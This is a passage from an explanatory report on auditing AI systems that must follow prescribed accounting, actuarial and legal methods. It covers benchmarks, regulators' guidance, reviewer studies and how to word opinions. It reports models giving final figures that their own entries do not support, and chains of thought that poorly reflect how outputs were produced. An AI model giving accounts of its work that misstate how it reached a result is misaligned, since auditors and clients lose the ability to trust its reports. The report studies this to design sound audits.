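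**Results that don't follow from the entries.** *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a causal requirement by checking whether a model's reported balance sheet followed from its own accounting entries. Six models were given bundles of invoices, contracts and bank statements for invented businesses. Each model had to write the entries, cite the supporting documents and report the final balance sheet. Software then applied the model's entries to the opening balances and calculated the resulting balance sheet.

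| Model | Correct balance sheet, as the model reported it | Correct balance sheet, calculated from the model's entries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% |

In at least 40% of the cases, DeepSeek Chat wrote entries that led to the right balance sheet but reported a wrong one, so its final figures didn't come from its entries. GPT-5's two scores agree, as we would expect if it had added up its entries, but this doesn't prove that it did. GPT-5 ran with little reasoning, and all six models now have newer competitors, so these scores are weak evidence about the best current systems.

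Ordinary software could add up the entries, but Tumpati and colleagues tested a different remedy. They showed three of the models the differences between their reported balance sheets and their own entries, then let them revise once. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, but the models became worse at detecting contradictions between the documents. Claude Haiku 4.5's detection rate fell by 52 points, Qwen's by 17 and Gemini's by 13, though Gemini's drop could be chance. A model shown that its figures disagree may try to reconcile them when it should report a problem. It is therefore safer to check the documents for contradictions before calculating the totals.

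In a smaller set of 143 cases, 52% of the Gemini entries with the right accounts and amounts cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions about citing reduced this error rate by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26.4. An auditor who followed one of these citations might find the wrong invoice behind a correct figure, and checking the figures alone would not reveal the error.

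The models did especially badly on cases involving the US counterpart of IFRS 15, where their entries led to the right balance sheet in only 4% to 25% of cases. Those cases often contained other difficult topics too, so revenue rules may not explain all the failures. Together, the six models correctly identified a faulty allocation between stand-alone prices in 62% of attempts, but revenue released at the wrong time in only 28%. They identified a bank statement with the wrong closing balance in 98%.

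*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 month-end tasks that 42 accounting experts created, set at ten invented companies. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the marking criteria on average. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that earlier models found difficult. The top score on the project's leaderboard, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, is now 71.5%, but that version has 100 tasks, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

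The marking covered only final answers, but the researchers also examined 74 failures by the three best models. Often a model found the right documents and calculated the right intermediate figures, then used a different basis later. In one task, Muse Spark 1.1 worked out a correct allocation but then rescaled the weights. Someone ticking off steps in its record would have found the required allocation and might have missed that the final answer didn't use it. An auditor therefore needs to trace each intermediate figure into the entry the company posts.

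In another task, the same model had to check costs that a law firm had paid on behalf of clients. It correctly reported that the firm's cost ledger agreed with its main accounts, since both showed a balance of zero. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of fees for outside lawyers as an expense when it should have recorded them as costs to recover from a client. The model had retrieved the lawyers' bills but never opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the fees. An action log would immediately show that the model had not opened this file.

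Older test results need some care. Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models*, asked models whether passages from company reports met 100 requirements of international accounting standards. GPT-4 averaged 71.65%, but the correct answer was "no" for 82 of the 100 requirements, and a program that always answered "no" would score about 74% by the same measure. The models also did better when they could give only a fixed answer than when they could explain their answers, so a company that chose its system on accuracy alone might get one that records no reasons.

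*Evaluating Accounting Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy of 17% for GPT-4 and 22% for GLM-4, both old models by then, on multi-step accounting problems. It also reports that models sometimes gave plausible answers that their written working did not support. In the test in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (2025), a model must find an error in a financial statement, cite the relevant US accounting guidance and correct the statement. Marking those parts separately would show whether a model that corrects an error can also identify the rule the company broke.

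### A prescribed calculation: life-insurance reserves

Some rules for actuaries prescribe a calculation, which an auditor can repeat. Others require care, such as understanding a model before relying on it, which an auditor can't check by repeating a calculation.

The minimum reserve for US life insurance, the amount an insurer must set aside for future claims, belongs mostly to the first kind. The rules are in the *Valuation Manual* of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a body of state insurance regulators, and state laws make the manual binding. Under the Texas Insurance Code, as published by Counsel Stack, a change to the manual needs approval from at least three quarters of the voting members, and those in favour must represent more than 75% of premiums.

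VM-20, the manual's chapter on life insurance, uses three figures. The *net premium reserve* comes from a formula with prescribed death rates and interest rates. The *deterministic reserve* comes from the insurer's own model of its business under a single economic scenario. The *stochastic reserve* comes from running many scenarios and averaging the worst 30% of the results. The rule combines them as follows:

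minimum reserve = net premium reserve + any excess over it of the greater of the deterministic and stochastic reserves

If the three figures are $100 million, $97 million and $111 million, the excess is $11 million and the reserve is $111 million. The reserve always equals the largest of the three, and Insurer Brain, an online insurance reference, describes it that way.

Taking the largest figure can hide a mistake in the others. Suppose, for simplicity, that an insurer runs ten scenarios, which require reserves of 80, 82, 85, 88, 90, 93, 97, 102, 110 and 121 million dollars. The worst 30% are the last three, which average $111 million. An AI system that averages all ten gets $94.8 million.

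| Net premium reserve | Deterministic reserve | Correct minimum reserve | Minimum reserve if the system averages all ten scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97 | 111 | 100 |
| 115 | 97 | 115 | 115 |

In the first row, the insurer sets aside $11 million too little. In the second, the same error doesn't affect the final figure, which is correct. An auditor who compares only final reserves will miss the error in some blocks of policies, so each of the three figures needs its own check. A missing figure isn't always a breach, because an insurer can leave out a modelled reserve for groups of policies that pass the manual's exclusion tests. If it does, the log should contain the test.

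The auditor also has to use the right edition of the manual. NAIC explains that each year's manual sets the minimum requirements for that year's valuation. One of the changes NAIC lists as planned for 2027 would let insurers reflect an "aggregation benefit" in the stochastic reserve. Aggregation means calculating the reserve for several groups of policies together, so that gains on one group can offset losses on another in the same scenario. The same policies could therefore need a smaller reserve under the new edition. According to a report in the papers for NAIC's August meeting (NAIC, 2026), the amendments had by then passed at committee level.

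Prescribed inputs can change too. The law firm Mitchell Williams reports that an NAIC committee adopted a new 2026 table of standard expenses for actuarial calculations. A model that uses last year's table from memory could apply every formula correctly and still get the wrong answer, so software should supply the current table.

### A credibility calculation

Actuaries often have to combine an insurer's own claims experience with broader information. Suppose an insurer expected 100 claims for every 10,000 policies and observed 120. The rise may be real, or it may be chance. *Credibility* is the weight the actuary gives to the observed figure:

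estimate = weight × observed figure + (1 − weight) × prior figure

A common method gives the observed figure full weight once the insurer has seen 1,082 claims. That number comes from requiring a 90% chance that the observed claim count is within 5% of its true average. If claims occur independently at a steady rate, the count typically varies by about the square root of its average. A 90% range extends 1.645 times that far on either side, so the average must be at least (1.645 / 0.05)², or about 1,082. With fewer claims, the weight is √(n / 1,082), where n is the number of claims.

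With 271 claims, the weight is 0.5 and the estimate is 110. A model that simply averages 120 and 100 also gets 110. The table adds a second shortcut, which leaves out the square root.

| Claims | Correct weight | Correct estimate | Simple average | Estimate without the square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.16 | 103.2 | 110 | 100.5 |
| 271 | 0.50 | 110.0 | 110 | 105.0 |
| 600 | 0.74 | 114.9 | 110 | 111.1 |
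| 1,082 | 1.00 | 120.0 | 110 | 120.0 |

A test at 600 claims distinguishes all three methods, provided the observed and prior figures differ by enough. If both were 120, every method would give 120. Averaging would go undetected at 271 claims, as would omitting the square root at 1,082.

Another useful test is to change the prior figure. With 1,082 claims, raising the prior figure from 100 to 110 should leave the estimate at 120. If the system simply averages the prior and observed figures, its estimate would rise from 110 to 115. With 271 claims, both methods would give 115 after the change.

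The conventional standard of 1,082 claims applies to how often claims occur. The cost of claims varies more, since one claim may be many times larger than another. If the standard deviation of claim size is twice the average, the standard for full credibility of total cost is five times higher, or 5,410 claims. An insurer with 1,082 claims would then give its own experience a weight of only 0.45. If its observed cost were 120 and the prior estimate were 100, the weighted estimate would be about 109. A system that used the lower standard would give the insurer's experience full weight and produce 120 without making any arithmetic error.

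### When the standard prescribes care

Under US Actuarial Standard of Practice 25, on credibility, the actuary should choose a procedure that is reasonable and suits its purpose, and take care in selecting the experience to combine with the insurer's own. It doesn't require the 1,082 standard or any other single formula, so an actuary could instead use a method named after Hans Bühlmann. In that method the weight is *n* / (*n* + *k*), where *n* is the number of claims and *k* depends on how much risks differ from one another and how much results vary by chance. If *k* is 271, this method gives 110 with 271 claims, the same as the other method. With 1,082 claims it gives 116 instead of 120.

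An auditor therefore can't call 116 wrong without knowing which method the actuary was supposed to use. If a regulator's rule or the insurer's own written procedure specifies the square-root formula, the auditor can redo the calculation and report any departure. If only Standard 25 applies, the auditor must judge whether the actuary chose the method for good reasons. This requires a record, made at the time, that compares the alternatives, explains why the outside data resemble the insurer's own policies, and shows who made the choice. Because an AI system could have drafted that record, the auditor should also ask the actuary to explain the choice without it.

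Under Standard 56, which covers modelling, an actuary should confirm that a model meets its intended purpose, understand its important weaknesses and take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of relying on it. When somebody else built the model, the actuary should try to gain a basic understanding of how it works, what its results depend on most and what its limits are. An actuary who can learn little about how the model works should disclose how far they relied on it.

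These duties are awkward to apply to a language model because an actuary can't follow its calculation as they could a spreadsheet's. The actuary can still learn a good deal about its behaviour. If the model extracts claims data for the credibility formula, for example, the actuary can measure how often it misreads a claim count and how much such errors change the estimate. Misreading 1,082 as 182 would reduce the weight from 1 to 0.41 and the estimate from 120 to about 108. The actuary could then require a second check on every claim count.

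Both standards are easier to meet if the actuary chooses the credibility method and ordinary code applies it, because the auditor can then examine the choice separately from the arithmetic.

### What regulators have said about AI

The US standards apply to an actuary's work whatever tools the actuary uses. The Actuarial Standards Board, which writes them, defines a model in Standard 56 as a simplified representation of relationships among real-world variables, entities or events. A machine-learning system that predicts claims clearly fits this definition, but a chatbot that drafts a report may not. In 2024 the American Academy of Actuaries, the profession's US public-policy body, published a nonbinding discussion paper that applies the existing standards to generative AI and leaves responsibility with the actuary.

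The NAIC has concentrated on insurers as companies. In its model bulletin of December 2023, which individual states can adopt, it expects insurers to keep a written programme for governing their AI systems, including those they buy from others, and tells them that regulators may ask for information about the data, testing and oversight behind a system. In 2025 an NAIC working group drafted an AI evaluation tool to make such requests more consistent. Its four parts cover how widely an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, how its high-risk systems work and what data they use. An examiner could use the answers to identify systems that need testing, but even a well-governed system can use the wrong formula.

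Rating models, which insurers use to set prices, receive closer technical review. Many states require insurers to file them. A 2020 NAIC paper lists information that state reviewers can request about a predictive model. NAIC specialists can also examine a filed model for a state, but the state makes its own decision. Once an insurer has filed a rating plan, it has to follow the calculation in that plan. Suppose the plan starts with a premium of $500, multiplies it by 1.2 for the area and by 0.9 for a claim-free record. The customer should pay $540. If an AI system quotes $545, the insurer has departed from its filing, even if $545 is a better prediction of the customer's claims. An auditor can use the filed factors to recalculate a large sample of quotes and investigate every difference.

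In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council sets technical standards for actuarial work, including work on insurance and pensions. The current version of its general standard, TAS 100, has applied since July 2023. It requires models to be fit for purpose and suitably controlled and tested, and actuaries to explain important limitations to the people who rely on their work. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the professional body, holds its members to a code of conduct that covers competence and care. Neither the standard nor the code prescribes a particular credibility formula. If an actuary used AI to help value a pension scheme, the auditor would first redo the calculation that the scheme's rules and the actuary's instructions specify, then ask the actuary for evidence that the AI was fit for the work it did.

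## Human review and what an auditor can sign

Organisations often respond to doubts about an AI system's method by having a qualified person sign each decision, which makes clear who is accountable. In UK company audits, for example, firms and "Responsible Individuals" (the people authorised to sign audit reports) remain accountable for audit quality when they use AI, according to a statement in PQ Magazine's *New innovative FRC guidance on audit and AI*. But people can be accountable for work they never examined, so a signature is weak evidence that anyone followed the prescribed method.

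A person's signature on a decision may satisfy a rule that requires only a named person's approval. If the rule requires that person's judgement, the auditor has to find out what the person did before signing. In either case, signing can't correct a wrong figure or change whether a step the AI wrote down influenced the decision.

### What the reviewer did before signing

Suppose a model gives a patient with chest pain a HEART score of 3, which means low risk, and a doctor has to approve the discharge. The doctor could score all five items from the notes, the ECG and the blood test before seeing the model's answer. If the doctor then decides from that score, it doesn't matter how the model got its 3, because the decision is based on the doctor's own calculation. Redoing the work this way meets a responsibility requirement. It can also make up for not having verified the model's method, but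 only for the patients whose scores the doctor recalculates, and the hospital then saves little time by using the model.

The doctor could instead check each step by looking at the model's points for each item, opening the evidence behind them and adding them up. This can also meet a responsibility requirement if the doctor is free to reach a different conclusion. In the 1936 livestock case, the US Supreme Court let assistants sift and analyse evidence for the official who decided, so a reviewer doesn't have to repeat everything. But the doctor should look beyond the passages the model cites. If the model rated the history from one line and left out a later note about pain spreading to the arm, the score could be too low even though every citation was accurate.

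A doctor who reads only "score 3, low risk" and approves it because it sounds sensible hasn't considered the evidence. That approval doesn't meet a requirement that the doctor take responsibility for the decision, even if the model adds a persuasive explanation.

To tell these kinds of review apart, an auditor needs a record of which documents the reviewer opened, what they changed, and whether they recorded a view before seeing the model's recommendation. An official who approves a forty-page file ten seconds after opening it hasn't read it. How often reviewers disagree with the model is harder to interpret. If officials changed 8% of recommendations in January and none in June, the model may have improved or the officials may have stopped checking.

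To test how well the officials catch errors, the auditor can plant some wrong recommendations in their queue, with a safeguard that stops these from reaching claimants. If the officials approve 15 of 60, they are missing about a quarter of that kind of error.

### How radiologists responded to wrong AI diagnoses

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) measured how often doctors follow an AI's mistakes in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to type a diagnosis for each of 20 cases, based on a short description and at least one scan. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, and they did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

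| Advice from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first, with short reasons | 65% for the first choice | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63.3% | 80.0% |
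| A diagnosis with a chain of thought | 80% | +12.2 points | No such cases | 30.4% |

The list of alternatives, known as a differential diagnosis, had the worst results when GPT-4's first choice was wrong. This is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one idea too soon. Perhaps the list made it seem that someone had already weighed the alternatives, but the experiment didn't test this.

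The chain of thought led to the best overall accuracy, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helped doctors find and correct errors. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with a chain of thought as with almost no explanation, which gives that conclusion little support. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote a chain of thought. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the chain of thought, but it made no significant difference in cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

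The rates for wrong diagnoses are also based on very few cases. GPT-4's accuracy implies five wrong diagnoses in the first format, seven in the second and four in the third. "Followed" means only that the radiologist typed the same diagnosis as GPT-4, so the figures include doctors who would have made the same mistake unaided. The cases were short puzzles from a medical journal, and GPT-4 is now an old model. An organisation should therefore measure how well its own reviewers perform.

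How often reviewers accept a system's errors could matter a lot. If a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions, 15 remain when reviewers accept 30% of them, and 40 remain when reviewers accept 80%.

No one in the experiment had to check whether GPT-4 had followed a prescribed method. A reviewer who looks only for wrong answers will approve every correct answer that came from a shortcut.

### The UK guidance on testing and review

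The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates UK auditors, gives detailed advice on combining tests of an AI tool with human review in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). The accountancy body ICAEW (2026) describes the guidance as a world first for audit regulators. The guidance codifies good practice rather than responding to known failures, according to ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*.

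The FRC separates three risks, illustrated here with a tool that looks for leases in a company's contracts. If the tool misses a lease, its output is deficient. If it finds every lease but the auditor treats its report as a summary of the whole contract, the auditor has misused a good output and may overlook other obligations. Even if the tool works and the auditor follows the firm's instructions exactly, those instructions may let the tool replace work that auditing standards require. The FRC calls this the risk of a non-compliant methodology.

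The methodology risk can be hard to notice. A traditional audit would test a sample of the transactions in a company's accounts. An AI tool might examine all of them but provide weaker evidence about each one. The FRC doesn't require the new procedure to be exactly as persuasive as the old one, as long as the firm doesn't overstate what the procedure shows and the audit as a whole meets the standards.

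Under the guidance, a firm certifies a tool for a particular use, so certification for summarising board minutes doesn't cover selecting contracts for testing. The firm should test the tool on a diverse range of cases, including ordinary ones, edge cases and ones that target any known weaknesses. A firm usually can't examine a model's training data and may not be able to examine a supplier's software. The FRC still allows firms to use tools they can't fully examine, but the lack of access may affect how much testing those tools need.

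The amount of testing also depends on how closely people will review the output. In the FRC's first example, a tool summarises board minutes and the auditor must still read the minutes. The firm can certify this tool even if it makes some mistakes, but would tolerate fewer mistakes if the auditor didn't have to read the minutes.

The second example is a tool that looks for contracts where a company may have recorded revenue incorrectly. A language model extracts relevant terms and assesses, for example, whether the promises in a contract are distinct. Software then calculates a risk score, and auditors test the contracts that score above a threshold. The model flags unclear cases for a person, but nobody routinely reviews how it classified each contract, so the firm has to rely much more on its earlier tests.

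In that example, a risky contract that wrongly gets a low score never reaches the auditors. The FRC expects them to watch for signs of this while testing the high-scoring contracts. They could check more directly by also examining a random sample of low-scoring ones. Finding no risky contracts among 59 would again be evidence that fewer than 5% of the low-scoring contracts are risky.

More testing can make up for less review when the concern is the quality of a tool's output, which is the FRC's main concern. But if the law requires an official to decide, a benefits agency can't substitute testing of its model for that official's judgement. An official who reviews only the model's conclusions also can't establish which method produced them.

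The FRC also suggests showing users the tool's chain of thought to help them interpret an output correctly. The chain of thought may help an auditor see what a lease report covers, but it is weak evidence of how the tool produced the report.

In both examples, the audit file records that the team used an AI tool and how the output affected its work. For the contract tool, the file also records why the tool suited that audit, which contracts it selected, what risks it found in them and what tests the auditors performed. The firm keeps the rest of the documentation centrally. According to XBRL International's *Auditing with AI?* (2025), the FRC's earlier guidance also covers both kinds of record. An outside reviewer needs both, because the audit file alone wouldn't show how the firm tested the tool or chose the threshold.

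### The US position

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates audits of US public companies, has no project to write a standard specifically for AI. Its November 2026 agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, lists research on technology and planned staff guidance on "super intelligence", meaning AI. The guidance will cover companies' use of AI in financial reporting and auditors' use of it. Separately, amendments to the PCAOB's quality-control standard take effect on 15 December 2026.

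Auditors and investors have pressed the board to do more. Christina Ho, then a board member, said that the board had fallen behind on technology and that firms needed clear guidance on validating and documenting AI (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). The following spring, AI ranked near the top of the issues for the board in dozens of comment letters (Bloomberg Law, *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*, 2026).

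For now, firms have to apply general auditing standards. According to an overview by CalCPA, a California accountants' association, recent amendments on technology-assisted analysis apply to 2026 audits but don't specifically address AI. Firms assume that the older standards let them use AI if they validate it properly, but the PCAOB hasn't formally confirmed this.

PCAOB inspectors have already criticised some firms for using AI to find unusual accounting entries without documenting how they calibrated the software, what data it used or how they dealt with false alarms. CalCPA notes that the missing documentation is a deficiency even if the output was correct. One board member worried that inspectors could demand so much documentation that AI would become harder to defend than manual sampling.

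Audits of private companies follow standards from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). These standards require working papers that let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand the AI procedures, the conclusions and the important judgements. A note that "AI tool was used" is not enough. Bacudo (2026) reported in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* that the AICPA issued a practice aid in October on the use of AI by both companies and their auditors.

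### When an audit meets a standard but misses its purpose

More standards won't necessarily produce better audits. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) studied audits of software that US crime laboratories use to interpret mixtures of DNA from several people. The software calculates a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how well the DNA fits two explanations, for example that the suspect and two strangers left it or that three strangers did. An analyst must first estimate how many people contributed, and a wrong estimate can greatly change the ratio.

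Laboratories must test the software before using it in criminal cases. A 2020 standard, ASB 018, calls for tests that include samples like those in the laboratories' real work, to establish the kinds of sample on which the software is reliable. Federal courts in two cases excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

Jin and colleagues examined five audit reports on STRmix, a leading program of this kind. All five could count as compliant with ASB 018, but none used the errors it found to restrict the kinds of sample the laboratory could analyse. Two audits gave the software the true number of contributors when measuring its performance, although analysts in real cases have to estimate that number. Those estimates are often wrong. In one New York audit, users underestimated the number in 25 of 40 five-person samples.

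The standard's wording allows such gaps. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate. A laboratory can satisfy the second requirement by changing the number of contributors and noting whether the likelihood ratio rises or falls, without measuring how often the answer becomes wrong. The standard also doesn't require laboratories to define acceptable performance in advance. Maryland's audit found false negative rates of up to 16% and concluded that the software had performed "as expected".

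Jin and colleagues read the standard as permissively as they could, so an accreditation body might have rejected some of these audits. Three of the five reports predated the standard, and only one claimed to comply with it. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases that involve this software. The study is therefore better evidence of what the standard allows than of what most laboratories do.

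A standard for AI methods could easily have the same weakness. "The agency shall consider whether the system follows the five steps" would let an agency comply by discussing the question. A better requirement would state who performs the tests, how many cases to test for each step, how many failures are acceptable and which claims the system may not decide. Jin and colleagues similarly recommend specifying responsibilities, minimum activities and necessary preliminary steps.

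The people who built the system shouldn't choose the tests. In at least one of the DNA audits, the laboratory explained in an opening memo that the software's developer had submitted the summary and data.

### Choosing the level of assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, an auditor gathers enough evidence to state a positive conclusion, such as "the results conform to the rule", with high but not absolute confidence. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work and states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the results don't conform.

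Neither limited nor reasonable assurance corresponds to a fixed failure rate or number of tests. An auditor might consider 299 test cases without a failure enough for reasonable assurance about one kind of benefit claim, but want many more for a system that sends patients home. The auditor's report should therefore give the number of cases and failures as well as the level of assurance.

Limited assurance can mislead if the auditor's checks rarely find problems. An auditor who has read only fifty tidy explanations from a model can truthfully write that nothing came to their attention. But people who see only a model's text may be unable to tell whether it followed the procedure, as the raters in Shin's study were unable to. A conclusion about the model's method needs evidence that could have revealed a shortcut.

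One report can give different levels of assurance for different parts of a system. For a disability benefits system, an auditor might give reasonable assurance that code applied the earnings limit correctly and limited assurance that the model extracted the earnings accurately. The auditor might give no assurance about how the model assessed what the claimant can still do.

### Scope, retesting and access

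The opinion should identify the rule and specification the auditor used, the exact model version and instructions, the kinds of case tested and the dates covered. For example, it might cover adult claims based on spinal disorders that one version of the system decided between 1 March and 31 May, and exclude claims based on mental impairments. The agency couldn't rely on that opinion if it later used the system to decide claims based on mental impairments.

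The FRC suggests that firms may need to certify a tool again after:

- an update that materially changes its performance
- a move to a materially different use
- signs of poor performance
- a relevant change in standards, regulatory guidance or internal policy
- a set period of time.

For a prescribed method, the auditor should also retest when the statute, any official table the method uses, or the mix of cases changes. The retest should include some new cases.

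A supplier can change a model that runs on its own servers without the customer noticing. The contract should require the supplier to give advance notice of changes and to keep the old version available long enough for the auditor to compare it with the new one. The auditor's opinion should state that it doesn't cover later versions.

The auditor also needs to submit test cases through the normal channel and choose which decisions to examine in the logs. If the supplier chooses the decisions, the auditor may see only the system's best work. A report from another independent assessor can help, but the auditor should still test the system on the kind of case the customer uses it for.

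If a supplier won't provide logs, the auditor may still be able to conclude that the results conform, but not that the system carried out the procedure. An organisation that needs assurance about the procedure shouldn't accept a conclusion about the results instead.

### Wording the opinion

The table gives the strongest statement each kind of evidence supports. The figures in the sample wording are invented, except for the relationship between 299 clean tests and a failure rate below 1%.

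| Evidence the auditor has | Strongest statement | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| A signature on each decision | A named person approved it | "An authorised official signed each decision. We did not establish what the official examined." |
| Reasons saved with each decision, which the auditor has compared with the rule and the file | The record conforms | "In the 120 decisions we read, the reasons address every required step and match the evidence in the file. We did not test whether those reasons produced the decisions." |
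| 299 independent tests of one kind of case, with no failures | The result conforms for that kind of case | "The system gave the required result in all 299 tests. This supports a failure rate below 1% for this kind of case, with 95% confidence." |
| Pairs of cases that differ in one fact | That fact affects the result as the rule requires | "Changing the claimant's age had the required effect in all 59 pairs. We did not examine the steps between the facts and the result." |
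| Complete logs, the code and successful reperformance | The procedure was executed, for the steps that ran in code | "In the 200 decisions we sampled, the code applied the required formula to the recorded facts, and the agency issued its result unchanged. We repeated each calculation and got the same figure." |
| Records of what reviewers opened and changed, and their results on planted errors | Qualified people reviewed the evidence | "Reviewers opened the underlying evidence in all 200 decisions we sampled. They also corrected 54 of 60 planted errors." |
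| Test results but no logs, because the supplier refused access | The result conforms, with no conclusion about the procedure | "The system gave the required result in all 299 tests. The supplier did not provide logs, so we express no conclusion on whether it executed the procedure." |

An auditor may need several of these statements because one can be true when another is false. Suppose a model misreads a payslip, and code then applies the correct formula to the wrong amount. The system has executed that part of the procedure, but the result doesn't conform. The result and the record can also both conform when the system never executed the procedure. The auditor should state each conclusion separately instead of writing "The AI complied with the law", which would hide these differences.
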